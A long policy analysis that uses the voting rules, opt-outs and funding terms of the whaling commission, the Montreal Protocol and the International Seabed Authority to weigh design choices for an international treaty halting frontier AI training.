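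The US State Department's *Status of International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (2013) lists when each country joined. Of the 18 newcomers, West Germany, Switzerland and Monaco were rich European states. The other 15 were developing countries, including China, India, Kenya, Senegal and five Caribbean islands. Antigua and Barbuda joined two days before the vote.

The winning proposal came from the Seychelles, and set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985–86 season. The congressional record includes a roll call, which confirms the usual figure of 25 votes to 7 with 5 abstentions. Matched with the joining dates, it divides like this:

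| Members | For | Against | Abstained | Absent | Support among votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined before 1980 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 63% |
| Joined 1980–82 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 100% |
| All | 25 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 78% |

The moratorium would have failed without the new members, assuming the older ones had voted the same way. It would also have failed if two of the five abstainers had voted no, because the 25 supporters would then have been slightly under the required three-quarters.

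The supporters had to bargain for this majority. The three-year delay was partly meant to reassure some non-whaling countries, which feared that the whaling states would walk out. The supporters had also pushed very low catch limits for the next season through a committee that needed only a simple majority. They then abstained while the whaling states raised those limits by about 6,000 whales in total, but got no promise in return that the whaling states would accept the ban. A three-year delay in an AI halt would leave time for four successive nine-month training runs.

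The moratorium is hard to reverse because it set catch limits at zero instead of temporarily suspending whaling. A suspension expires unless members renew it, but a limit of zero stays until three-quarters of them vote to raise it. Japan's 2018 attempt to reopen commercial whaling lost by 41 votes to 27, according to the Earth Island Institute's *ECO IWC Rejects Japan's Push for Commercial Whaling*. It needed 51 of those 68 votes. The three-quarters rule had delayed the moratorium for ten years, but it has since protected it for more than forty. An AI treaty could protect a halt in the same way, although a frontier state that expected to want the halt lifted later would be less willing to sign.

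### What the whaling states did next

Seven countries voted against the moratorium, and they took very different routes afterwards. The University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* records the objections:

| State | Response to the zero limits |
|---|---|
| Brazil, South Korea | Filed no objection, so the limits bound them |
| Peru | Objected, then withdrew its objection in July 1983 |
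| Soviet Union | Objected; Russia has kept the objection, so the limits do not bind it |
| Norway | Objected, has kept the objection and still hunts commercially |
| Japan | Objected, withdrew in stages in 1987 and 1988, and left the commission in 2019 |
| Iceland | Filed no objection, left in 1992 and returned in 2002 with an exemption |

The right to object was weaker in practice than on paper, because the United States was willing to punish countries for using it. Under American law, a country that undermined the whaling rules would automatically lose at least half of its fishing allocation in US waters, and the president could ban imports of its fish. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations*, cites the legal scholar David Caron's conclusion that several whaling states would have opted out and kept whaling if not for such sanctions.

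Japan continued to hunt after it withdrew its objection. The convention lets each government license its own whalers to kill whales for research, and Japan used this provision to run a large programme in the Antarctic. Australia won a case against the programme at the International Court of Justice in 2014. After losing the 2018 vote, Japan left the commission, giving up its vote and its duty to obey the commission's decisions, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. In 2024, members passed a resolution supporting the moratorium by 37 votes to 12. They were responding to what the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* calls a "recent and significant expansion" of Japanese whaling.

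Iceland had missed its chance to object in 1982, so it left, and in 2001 it applied to rejoin with a reservation exempting it from the zero catch limits. Members refused by 19 votes to none, with 16 states taking no part, and refused again in May 2002 by 25 votes to 20. That October they let it in by 19 votes to 18. Nineteen governments filed protests, and some refused to treat Iceland as a member, but it kept its seat and its exemption. An AI treaty with a strict deadline for objections would need an equally strict rule on states that leave and rejoin.

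### How many whales it saved

Commercial whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century and around 70,000 a year at the peak, according to the campaign group Humane Society International. Jennifer D. (2026) reports in *IWC70 Hobart 2026* that the total since 1986 is more than 45,000. That is about 1,100 a year.

The moratorium explains only part of the fall. The commission had already cut its commercial catch limits from 37,500 whales in 1973 to 12,371 in 1982. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) points out that whalers were running out of whales, that consumers were losing interest, and that some fleets had stopped before the ban. A fairer comparison, between the last limits before the moratorium and the average since, still shows a drop of about 90%, some of which would probably have happened anyway.

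It is still a good result for a body that cannot enforce its own rules. Japan, Norway and Iceland are the only countries to have hunted commercially since the late 1980s. Russia is also free to hunt commercially but has not done so. *Almost Saving Whales* (2012) calls the regulation of whaling a tremendous success, but warns that the commission was so divided it might not survive. It has survived so far, and all 89 members attended its 2026 meeting in Hobart.

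The whaling states have a serious complaint about how the majority used its votes. The convention requires decisions to be based on scientific findings, and the commission's Scientific Committee had not recommended a total ban. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) describes the organisation as "hijacked" by the environmental movement.

 

Japan's commissioner also accused the Americans of a double standard. They wanted to ban Japan's hunt for minke whales, which numbered in the hundreds of thousands, while protecting the right of indigenous Alaskans to hunt bowheads, of which fewer than 4,000 remained. The Americans answered that subsistence hunting is different from commercial hunting, and the commission agreed. A frontier state that supported an AI halt but wanted its military exempted would invite the same accusation and have a much weaker answer.

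### Recruiting small states and paying for votes

When every member has one vote and any state can join, both sides have a reason to recruit new members. A three-quarters rule gives the blocking side a stronger reason, because each vote against cancels three in favour. In 2024 a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed with 40 votes in favour and 14 against, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling*. It would have passed if one opponent had stayed away.

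Critics have long accused Japan of buying votes with aid. Dippel tested this with data on aid to 148 developing countries from 1982 to 2006 and voting records from 1991 onwards. The study counts a country as part of Japan's bloc in any year when it voted with Japan on more than 75% of proposals. When a country entered the bloc, Dippel compared the change in its aid from Japan with the change in its aid from the three main donors on the other side (the United States, Britain and France). This helps rule out explanations that would affect all donors alike, such as a country becoming more open to the world.

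With all the controls included, a country that voted with Japan's bloc received about $11 more Japanese aid per inhabitant each year, and about $8 less from the opposing donors. Japanese aid rose only after a country joined the bloc, by about $18 per inhabitant within two years, and stayed at the higher level. Aid from the opposing donors had started to fall before the country joined. Those donors may have cut aid to punish countries for their votes, but countries that were already losing Western aid may also have turned to Japan.

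The study tracks changes that happened together and is not an experiment, and a handful of small Caribbean islands account for much of the Japanese result. Dippel also wrongly gives the required majority as two-thirds, but this does not affect the estimates. The design is still more convincing than those of earlier studies by Miller and Dolšak and by Strand and Truman, which looked only at Japanese aid.

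These votes were cheap. For Antigua and Barbuda, with roughly 90,000 people, $18 per person comes to about $1.6 million a year. OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution* cites a higher estimate from the country's own commissioner of more than $200 million in Japanese assistance over two decades. Even that is only about $10 million a year, while the most expensive AI training run costs hundreds of millions. Governments would presumably charge more for a vote on AI, but a frontier state or one of its companies could afford it.

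Six Caribbean commissioners gave a different account in a joint statement, published in Scoop's *Caribbean Nations Applaud Whaling Commission*. They alleged that anti-whaling groups had originally paid for Caribbean memberships and supplied their own people as commissioners. "That's how they got the moratorium through," they said. Their governments later replaced these commissioners and began to support hunting whales that were not endangered, which the six described as a matter of principle. They also complained that campaigners had threatened to boycott their countries' bananas and tourism.

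The claim about 1982 is only partly right. Three of the six countries voted for the moratorium, and it would still have passed by 22 votes to 7 without them. It would have failed if all three had voted against it.

A state's position can also reflect both principle and payment. Antigua's prime minister, Lester Bird, said he saw no reason not to support Japan in return for assistance as long as the whales were not endangered, according to a press release on Scoop. His country had voted for the moratorium in 1982, and in 2026 it proposed a resolution that could have brought back commercial whaling. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that Grenada withdrew the text on the last day of the Hobart meeting. A poll shortly before had found that most Antiguans opposed commercial whaling.

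An AI body open to all 193 UN members would soon have no states left to recruit, but its members could still sell their votes. Secret ballots might help, since a buyer could not check how a member had voted. Japan itself proposed them at every meeting of the International Whaling Commission from 2001 to 2006. But secret ballots would also prevent citizens from finding out how their own government had voted, a serious drawback in a body whose legitimacy depends on representing them.

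### Why one objection could defeat an AI halt

The right to object kept Norway inside the whaling commission. A few objections made the moratorium less effective but not pointless. The damage from Norway's whaling was limited to the whales that Norwegians killed, and every other country that stopped hunting still saved whales.

Objections would undermine a halt on AI training more than they undermined the whaling moratorium. If the United States objected and China obeyed, American companies could still train the model that the halt was supposed to prevent, and that model would affect other countries too. China would fall behind while it complied, so it would probably object as well if it had another 90 days to do so. A right to opt out would therefore amount to a veto for the two frontier states, even if the other 191 UN members voted for a halt.

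Sanctions are also less promising than they were for whaling. The United States could threaten Japan's access to fish because it had a large market, valuable waters and no commercial whaling industry to protect. In AI, the United States would be one of the states that others needed to restrain. The European Union could close its market and the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, but neither has as much leverage over the United States as the United States had over Japan's fishing fleet.

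An opt-out might still be useful for other countries. No one in Argentina or Nigeria is close to reaching a limit of 10^26 operations, so either country could object to it with little immediate risk. Both would remain in the agreement, where they could report incidents and perhaps withdraw their objections later. The risk would grow as the limit fell or as developers moved chips to countries that had opted out. A treaty could reduce that risk by ending a state's right to object once the computing power on its territory passed a set amount.

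The alternative is to bind states that vote no, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does for some decisions. A frontier state that refused to comply would have to break the agreement or leave it. Leaving was easy for Japan, which kept its ships and went back to commercial whaling within months. MIRI's drafts would require a departing state to disable its large chip clusters before leaving, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China do so.

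## The Montreal Protocol: equal blocs of rich and poor states

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, a government that votes against a tighter limit must still obey it. Every UN member belongs to the treaty. Since 1990, its poorer members have had as much voting power as the rich countries that used nearly all of the chemicals it controls.

The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs set off a chain reaction high in the atmosphere that destroys ozone, the gas that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs last for 40 to 150 years, so the damage continues long after their release. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Protocol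 two years later.

The treaty limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), capped CFC consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, at 80% of that level from 1993 and at 50% from 1998. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay these limits by ten years.

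### Why the treaty needed countries that used few CFCs

In 1987 the developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88% of its CFCs, according to Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. They could have cut most of the world's use by themselves. But CFCs were cheap, safe to handle and easy to make, and by 1989 China had 12 CFC factories and India had four. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, cites a forecast, made at the time, that these two countries alone would account for a third of world consumption by 2008.

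The ten-year delay made this problem worse. China had about 1.1 billion people, so at 0.3 kilograms each it could have used 330,000 tonnes a year without breaking the rules. The whole world produced only about 900,000 tonnes a year in the early 1970s.

The treaty pressured outsiders by banning trade in the chemicals between members and non-members. A country that imported its CFCs had to join or lose its supply. But China and India could make their own, and as DeSombre points out, they might have supplied other countries that stayed out.

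India and China both refused to sign the protocol in 1987. India argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it, and it feared depending on foreign companies for the replacement chemicals. A Chinese official admitted that ozone loss would hurt China more than any other country, but said China would keep making CFCs because it had to modernise. Governments may take a similar view of AI and refuse to sign an agreement even if they recognise the danger.

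### What India and China got by holding out

The members met in London in June 1990 to strengthen the treaty. The UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) lists 54 members and 42 non-members at the meeting. India and China were non-members and had no vote, but they greatly influenced the result.

Under UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, rich members would pay "all agreed incremental costs", the extra expense that developing countries incurred by complying. They would also take "every practicable step" to transfer the replacement technology on fair terms. China had asked for the substitutes free of charge and India had wanted a guaranteed transfer, so this was less than either had sought. The amendment also linked developing countries' duties to the money and gave those countries a stronger vote.

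The donors made some of the money conditional on more countries joining. The first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million if more developing countries became members, according to *Saving the Planet by Degrees* (2021), a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. India's delegate told the meeting that the old text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. China joined soon afterwards, and India joined in 1992.

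Pfluger concludes that money and technology mattered most to the Indian and Chinese governments, and that India also wanted to avoid the trade ban. The new voting rule probably mattered less, although DeSombre thinks equal voting power over the money helped reassure both rich and poor countries. A vote alone might therefore not have been enough to persuade India and China to join.

### Who could block a tighter limit

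Members can vote on a change to the limits only if they have tried and failed to reach consensus. Under the 1987 rule, a change needed the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and those supporters had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption. A few large consumers could therefore block a change that nearly everyone else wanted, but the developing countries together consumed too little to block one this way.

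The London Amendment replaced the consumption test with a double majority. A change still needs two-thirds of all votes, but it now also needs a majority among the developing countries covered by the ten-year delay and a majority among the other members. The table shows how many opponents could defeat a change if every member voted. Of the 53 member states that attended the London meeting, 20 were in the developing group. The European Community was also a party, but it had no vote beyond those of its own member states.

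| | London meeting, 1987 rule | London meeting, 1990 rule | Today's members, 1990 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | 20 | 20 | 147 |
| Other members | 33 | 33 | 50 |
| Votes needed to pass | 36 | 36 | 132 |
| Opponents needed if all are developing countries | 18 | 10 | 66 |
| Opponents needed if all are other members | 18, or fewer if they consume over half | 17 | 25 |

In 1990 the change mainly helped the developing countries. Under the old rule, the 33 richer members needed only three developing countries to reach two-thirds, while the new rule required 11. Today the double majority mainly protects the richer members. The developing countries now have enough votes to reach two-thirds on their own, but 25 of the 50 richer members can block them. Designers of a similar rule for AI should therefore check how it would work after most of the world had joined.

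If an AI treaty copied the 1987 rule but measured computing power instead of CFCs, the United States would have a veto and China would not, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. A double majority avoids this imbalance. However, if one group contained only the two frontier states, each of them would have a veto, which no single country has in either ozone group.

The 1987 text also made the planned halving of CFC use difficult to cancel. Cancelling it required two-thirds of the members voting, and those members had to represent two-thirds of consumption, so countries with slightly more than a third of either could keep the cut in place. MIRI's first draft has no comparable protection against a simple majority raising its training limit.

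### Changing the limits without new signatures

The double majority applies to *adjustments*, which tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to approve it. Adding a new chemical or changing the treaty's institutions requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The London meeting adopted both kinds of change on 29 June 1990. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment needed 20 ratifications and took effect on 10 August 1992, more than two years after the meeting. In September 1999 the treaty had 170 members, but only 136 had accepted the London Amendment and only 99 had accepted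 the next amendment, from 1992.

Adjustments made the treaty much stricter. In 1987 developed countries agreed only to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. They could do this quickly because they did not have to negotiate a new treaty each time.

In an AI treaty, lowering the training limit could be an adjustment, while extending the treaty to cover how people use existing models would need an amendment. But the Montreal Protocol's timetable for adjustments would be too slow. Its secretariat must send members a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting, and the adjustment normally takes effect six months after the official notice of the decision, so a change takes at least a year. A nine-month training run could start and finish in that time. An AI body would need much shorter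 periods, or officials who could issue interim orders.

As of 2014, members of the Montreal Protocol had never used their right to vote and had reached every decision, including the London package, by consensus (Kemp, 2014, *Framework for the Future*). Kemp argues that the possibility of a vote encourages compromise, since a government that holds out too long may lose and get nothing. The UN climate convention never adopted a voting rule because Saudi Arabia blocked one before the members' first conference. Its members therefore need consensus, and in 2013 Russia held up one of its committees for two weeks by refusing to accept an agenda.

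This comparison supports Kemp's argument but does not prove it, because ozone negotiators also had money to offer and a much cheaper problem to solve. They might have reached consensus anyway. Still, the climate case is a good reason to settle the voting rule before an AI body has anything to vote on.

A member of the Montreal Protocol that objects to an adjustment can leave on a year's notice once it has been subject to the limits for four years. It would then face the trade ban. Japan faced no comparable penalty under the whaling convention when it left and resumed commercial whaling.

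### The Multilateral Fund

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' compliance costs. Its Executive Committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from the other parties, and each group chooses its own. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority of each group. When all 14 members vote, a decision needs ten votes, including at least four from each group, so four members of either group can block a payment. The chair alternates between the groups each year. UNEP's *Executive Committee* lists a chair from Lesotho and a vice-chair from Australia.

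Countries that contribute more do not get extra votes. Under the first scale of contributions, in UNEP's *Appendices to Decision II/8 ("financial mechanism")*, the United States paid a quarter of the budget, about $13.3 million a year, but had one of 14 votes. The Multilateral Fund could pay to convert factories, license patents, retrain workers and close plants early. The Fund says it also trains customs officers and supports national ozone offices.

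The Fund had contributed more than $3.8 billion by 2018 (Birmpili, 2018, *Montreal Protocol at 30*). The Anthropic and Amazon data centre at New Carlisle cost about nine times as much.

Developing countries also have some protection if the money does not arrive. A country that has done what it can may notify the treaty's secretariat that it cannot meet its limits because of inadequate funding or technology. The other members may not start non-compliance proceedings against it before their next meeting, where they decide what to do by the same double majority. The notice does not cancel the limits, but it makes the donors account for the support they promised.

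Some governments took advantage of these terms. A country could expand its CFC industry during the ten-year delay and later ask the Fund to pay for converting it. In 1996 China sought money to convert one plant making halons, which also destroy ozone, while it was building others. The committee disallowed this kind of funding and also refused to pay for plants built after August 1995. In 1999 Malaysia indicated that it would delay its CFC phase-out until more money was available.

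The delay also encouraged smuggling. Factories in developing countries could legally make CFCs after richer countries had banned them, and smugglers sold some of these to Americans and Europeans. Russia, which missed its own deadline, was another source. Industry estimates from 1995 suggested that up to 20% of the CFCs in use might have come from the black market. DeSombre expected this trade to shrink as people replaced old air conditioners. DeSombre also thought the treaty would not have been politically possible without different deadlines for rich and poor countries.

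### Results

The treaty has worked very well. Seventeen countries joined in the year after the London meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, and all UN members eventually joined. By 2018, members had phased out 99% of the controlled ozone-destroying chemicals from historic baselines. Birmpili, who ran the treaty's secretariat at the time, reports that scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its pre-1980 condition around 2050, and the Antarctic hole by about 2070.

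Developing countries have largely met their commitments. EIA (2025) finds them ahead of schedule in phasing out HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that replaced many CFCs, but also criticises the Fund for leaving money unspent.

Amending the treaty is still slow. In 2016 members agreed to cut HFCs, later substitutes that do not harm ozone but warm the climate. Reaching that agreement took six years of discussion and another year of formal negotiation, and the amendment took effect in 2019. It sets separate schedules for developed countries and two groups of developing countries, and the second developing group does not have to freeze its HFC consumption until 2028.

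### Substitutes and the companies that sold them

Companies could sell substitutes for what the ozone treaty banned, an advantage that an AI halt would lack. Jehn (2026) argues that the main producers supported a phase-out only after they had found substitutes, and that DuPont, an American chemical company, was well placed to profit from selling them. DeSombre disputes the timing. DuPont had stopped looking for CFC substitutes around 1980 and started again only in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Producers announced competitively priced substitutes for some uses in 1988.

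According to DeSombre, governments agreed to the first cuts before they knew replacements would be ready, but substitutes were on sale by the time governments agreed to end CFC use altogether. Many of these substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the chemicals they replaced, so producers benefited from a treaty that forced customers to switch.

An AI company under a halt could keep selling its existing models and would save the cost of its next training run. The leading company might even welcome a rule that stopped its rivals from catching up. But these companies have paid for enormous data centres expecting better models, and a halt would not give them a new product to sell. Research may eventually produce a safer way to build advanced AI, which companies could sell as DuPont sold its new refrigerants, but treaty drafters cannot count on that.

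Giving poorer countries ten extra years to comply helped bring them into the ozone treaty, but a similar delay in an AI treaty would also be dangerous. Chemical companies set up joint ventures in developing countries to keep making CFCs, and AI companies could likewise move chips to any country where large training runs were still legal. One such run might produce the model that everyone else had agreed not to build, so poorer countries would need some other concession.

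### Who could threaten to build AI later

China and India had leverage in 1990 because they could make large quantities of CFCs without anyone's help. Few non-frontier states would have similar leverage over AI. Nearly all advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so the members of an AI treaty could withhold chips that outsiders cannot easily make themselves.

India is again one of the better-placed countries, although it would still need imported chips. The United Arab Emirates has data centres, and France and Canada have their own AI developers. If one of these countries refused to join, the frontier states would have to worry about what it might train, or let others train, on its territory.

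Supplier states such as the Netherlands have a different kind of leverage, and they would probably lose sales of chips and chipmaking machines in a halt. The ozone fund compensates only developing countries, so an AI fund that copied it would pay nothing to some of the non-frontier states with the most to lose.

Most poor countries could not train a frontier model today, but might be able to in a few years if training keeps getting cheaper. On the low estimate that Barnett cites, better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 5×10^26 operations today would take about 2×10^24 in five years. A thousand H100 chips could do that in less than a month and would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices. Many governments could afford this, although chip tracking and limits on research are meant to prevent it.

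Poor countries might therefore have more bargaining power in the fifth year of a halt than in the first. Donors under the Montreal Protocol renegotiate their contributions every three years, which gives recipients a regular chance to ask for more. A poor country that accepted a single payment for joining an AI treaty would lose that chance.

### What an AI fund would pay for

An AI fund could start by paying for compliance, such as keeping registers of chips, training customs officers and moving computers into buildings that inspectors can monitor. It could also buy computers from owners who would rather sell than accept monitoring. A cluster of 16 H100s, the size at which MIRI's drafts require monitoring, cost about $500,000 in 2025. A thousand such clusters would cost about $500 million, slightly less than the $540 million that donors to the ozone fund agreed to provide for 2018 to 2020.

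The benefits that countries lose under a halt would be much harder to price. The ozone fund can estimate what new equipment for a refrigerator factory will cost, but nobody can calculate what Kenya would have gained from a model that no company was allowed to train. It would probably be easier to give countries access to existing AI. An AI fund could pay for hospitals and schools to use current models, for testing in local languages, and for the regional computing pools proposed at Bridgetown.

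Several current proposals include benefits of this kind. Congo's government has backed a fund to build AI capacity, and the Call for Control promises not to widen the gap in access. MIRI's second draft would let members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, but they would have no vote on who gets access. A committee like the ozone fund's, with half its seats held by recipient countries, would make that offer more credible. If the Future of Life Institute is right that many countries will insist on a share of AI's benefits before joining, those countries will also want a way to respond if the benefits never arrive.

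The ozone treaty's protection for countries that do not receive their money would need one change. These countries could delay their reporting or their contributions to the budget, but the training limit would have to stay in force. Little harm would follow if Nigeria stopped reporting its small clusters until the next annual meeting. But if the United Arab Emirates could exceed the training limit for that long, a company might complete a frontier run there.

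The members would also have to decide whether China pays money or receives it. China is a developing country under the ozone treaty, and the Fund covered most of its conversion costs. It might claim the same status under an AI treaty, but it would probably rather pay. Under a double majority of frontier and non-frontier states, China would lose its veto if it joined the recipients, and the United States would be the only member of the other group.

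## The seabed authority: interest groups that can each block

The Montreal Protocol sorts its members into two groups, either of which can block a tighter limit. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, sorts most of its 36-member Council into four groups, and a majority of any one group can block an ordinary decision. Most of the Authority's members have no means of mining the deep sea. The United States, which had the largest economy when the Authority was founded in 1994, has never joined.

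### The common heritage of mankind

Polymetallic nodules are potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They lie mainly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. In the 1960s companies in a few industrial countries began to consider mining them. Poorer countries feared these companies would take the best deposits before anyone else could compete. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the deep seabed as the *common heritage of mankind*, and the General Assembly adopted the principle in 1970.

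Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments adopted in 1982 and which became binding on its members in 1994, no state may claim any part of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026). Mining there must benefit humanity as a whole, with particular attention to developing countries, and states must share the proceeds fairly. A mining company needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from a member state. The Authority also sets aside some areas for developing countries and for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run.

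Lesotho has no coast, but it gets a say over mining in the Pacific because the seabed nodules belong to it as much as to Japan. States without frontier AI developers cannot make the same argument about AI training, because a data centre in Virginia stands on American territory. Their claim to a vote on its use has to rest on the harm that a dangerous model could do to them. That claim is harder to win, although the ozone treaty restricted factories on national territory for a similar reason.

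### Thirty-six seats and four chambers

Every member has one vote in the Authority's Assembly, where matters of substance need a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. But on anything that the Council also handles, the Assembly must act on the Council's recommendation or send the matter back. The International Seabed Authority's *The Council* gives the tests for a Council seat and the current members:

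| Group | Who qualifies | Members in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A (4 seats) | Large consumers or importers of the minerals | China, Italy, Japan, Russia |
| B (4 seats) | States from among the eight largest investors in seabed mining | France, Germany, India, South Korea |
| C (4 seats) | Major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa |
| D (6 seats) | Developing states with special interests, such as islands, landlocked states and the least developed | Bangladesh, Brazil, Jamaica, Lesotho, Nauru, Uganda |
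| E (18 seats) | Members chosen to balance the regions | Argentina, Britain, Cameroon, Costa Rica, Ghana, Indonesia, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Sierra Leone, Singapore, Spain, Tanzania, Tonga, Trinidad and Tobago |

The regional formula for the whole Council gives ten seats to Africa, nine to Asia and the Pacific, eight to the Western group, seven to Latin America and the Caribbean, and three to Eastern Europe. That adds up to 37, one more than the Council has, so one region is always a seat short. That region may send a member who can speak but not vote.

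The Democratic Republic of Congo had no seat in 2026, although cobalt from the seabed would compete with cobalt from its mines. The four seats for land-based exporters went to other countries. A state's interest can therefore be represented by governments whose economies have much less at stake.

The Council also tries for consensus first. If that fails, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) requires two-thirds of the members voting, and a majority of any one of four chambers can block the decision. Groups A, B and C are each a chamber, and the developing countries in groups D and E form the fourth, which had 20 members in 2026. Britain, Norway, Poland and Spain belonged to no chamber, so their votes counted only towards the two-thirds.

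China, Japan and Russia could therefore defeat a proposal that the other 33 members supported. The rule helps the developing countries much less. Any 13 members can already block a decision by denying it a two-thirds majority, so if everyone votes, their chamber matters only when a proposal has 11 or 12 opponents and at least 11 of them belong to it. The four investors need only three opponents instead of 13. If an AI body adopted chambers, governments would have good reason to fight over seats in the small ones.

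Some decisions, including the adoption of rules for commercial mining, still require consensus, so any one Council member can hold them up by objecting. The Authority has been working on these rules since 2014, according to Mongabay (2026).

### Plans that stand unless the Council rejects them

A company that wants a contract submits a plan to the Legal and Technical Commission, whose 41 experts the Council elects. The commission reviews the plan and votes by simple majority. If it recommends approval, the plan stands unless the Council votes to reject it. A rejection needs two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, so any one chamber can block it. If the Council makes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan is approved automatically.

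With all 36 members voting, the two rules compare like this:

| | Ordinary decision | Rejecting a recommended plan |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed in favour | 24 | 24 |
| Opponents needed, from anywhere on the Council | 13 | 13 |
| Opponents needed, if all sit in group A, B or C | 3 | 2 |
| Opponents needed, if all sit in the developing chamber | 11 | 10 |

India and South Korea could save a mining plan that the other 34 members wanted to reject, because the other two of the four votes in the investors' chamber are not a majority. If the commission recommends against a plan or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve it, but only under its ordinary voting rule.

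Reversed voting protects investors when the Council cannot agree, and it shifts much of the decision to the experts on the commission. In practice, 21 of the 41 commissioners could approve a mine unless nearly the whole Council opposed it, so states have a strong reason to care who sits on the commission.

An AI treaty could use the same rule to protect a halt. Technical staff would order a training run to stop, and the order would stand unless the council overturned it. MIRI's interim orders, by contrast, lapse after 30 days unless the council confirms them. Requiring a vote to overturn an order, rather than to confirm it, would make it much harder for one frontier state to end a halt, so a frontier state might refuse to sign.

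### What the 1994 agreement gave away

President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the Convention in 1982 because of its seabed terms, and other industrial countries also stayed out. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified it, nearly all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). That was enough to bring the treaty into force that November. But the new seabed authority would have lacked the countries with the money and technology to start seabed mining.

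The 1994 agreement cancelled members' duty under the 1982 convention to finance the Enterprise's first mine. It also dropped the rules that obliged miners to share their technology, so developing countries would have to buy it on the open market or form joint ventures. The agreement replaced limits on seabed production, which had protected mines on land, with a promised fund for developing countries whose mineral exports suffered. The fund's money would come only from contractors' payments and voluntary contributions.

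The chambers and the American seat also date from that agreement. The 1982 text had reserved a seat for the largest consumer of the minerals, which could have passed to China later. The new text reserves one for the state that had the largest economy on 16 November 1994, the day the Convention took effect, so it stays reserved for the United States even if another economy outgrows it.

The seat does not carry a veto over ordinary decisions. The United States would replace Italy in group A, where it would need two of China, Japan and Russia to join it in a blocking majority. But it could stop the mining rules alone, because they need consensus.

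The United States signed the agreement in 1994, and President Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate, which has to approve treaties by a two-thirds vote but has never voted on this one. Germany, Japan, France, Britain and Russia all joined by the end of 1997, and the Authority now has 172 member states. The concessions were mainly meant to bring in the United States, but they helped to bring in nearly every other industrial country instead.

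The Authority is still holding the seat for the United States. In July 2026 the Assembly re-elected Italy on the understanding that it would step aside if the United States joined. This is a small sacrifice for the other members. The concessions on technology, production and the Enterprise were a greater loss, because they took effect whether or not the United States ratified, and developing countries now have little chance of reversing them.

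An AI treaty could make such concessions depend on ratification, as the ozone donors did when they held back $80 million until more countries joined. An American president's signature does not mean the United States has accepted a treaty. Better terms might still not have persuaded the Senate, because some senators objected to any international body having authority over Americans, and no division of seats would resolve that objection. The White House now objects to UN authority over AI in much the same way.

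### Nauru and the two-year clause

Another concession lets a sponsoring state give the Council two years to finish the mining rules if one of the state's companies intends to apply for a mining contract. If the Council misses that deadline and an application is pending, it must "none the less consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's mining plan under whatever rules exist.

In June 2021 Nauru (now Naoero), a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, became the first to use the clause. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. By using the clause, one of the smallest members set a deadline for all the others, which it could not have done by voting.

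The deadline passed in July 2023 without any rules. Members disagreed about whether the clause obliged them to approve a mine, a question the Pew Charitable Trusts (2022) had listed among several "significant unanswered legal questions". NORI did not apply through the Authority, so nobody had to settle the question. The Council also missed its next target, and talks will resume in March 2027.

Nauru could force a timetable but not an agreement. If an AI treaty let any member demand a ruling on whether a capability trigger had been met, it would need to specify what happens if the council fails to rule in time. If the treaty's purpose were safety, the obvious default would be a temporary halt.

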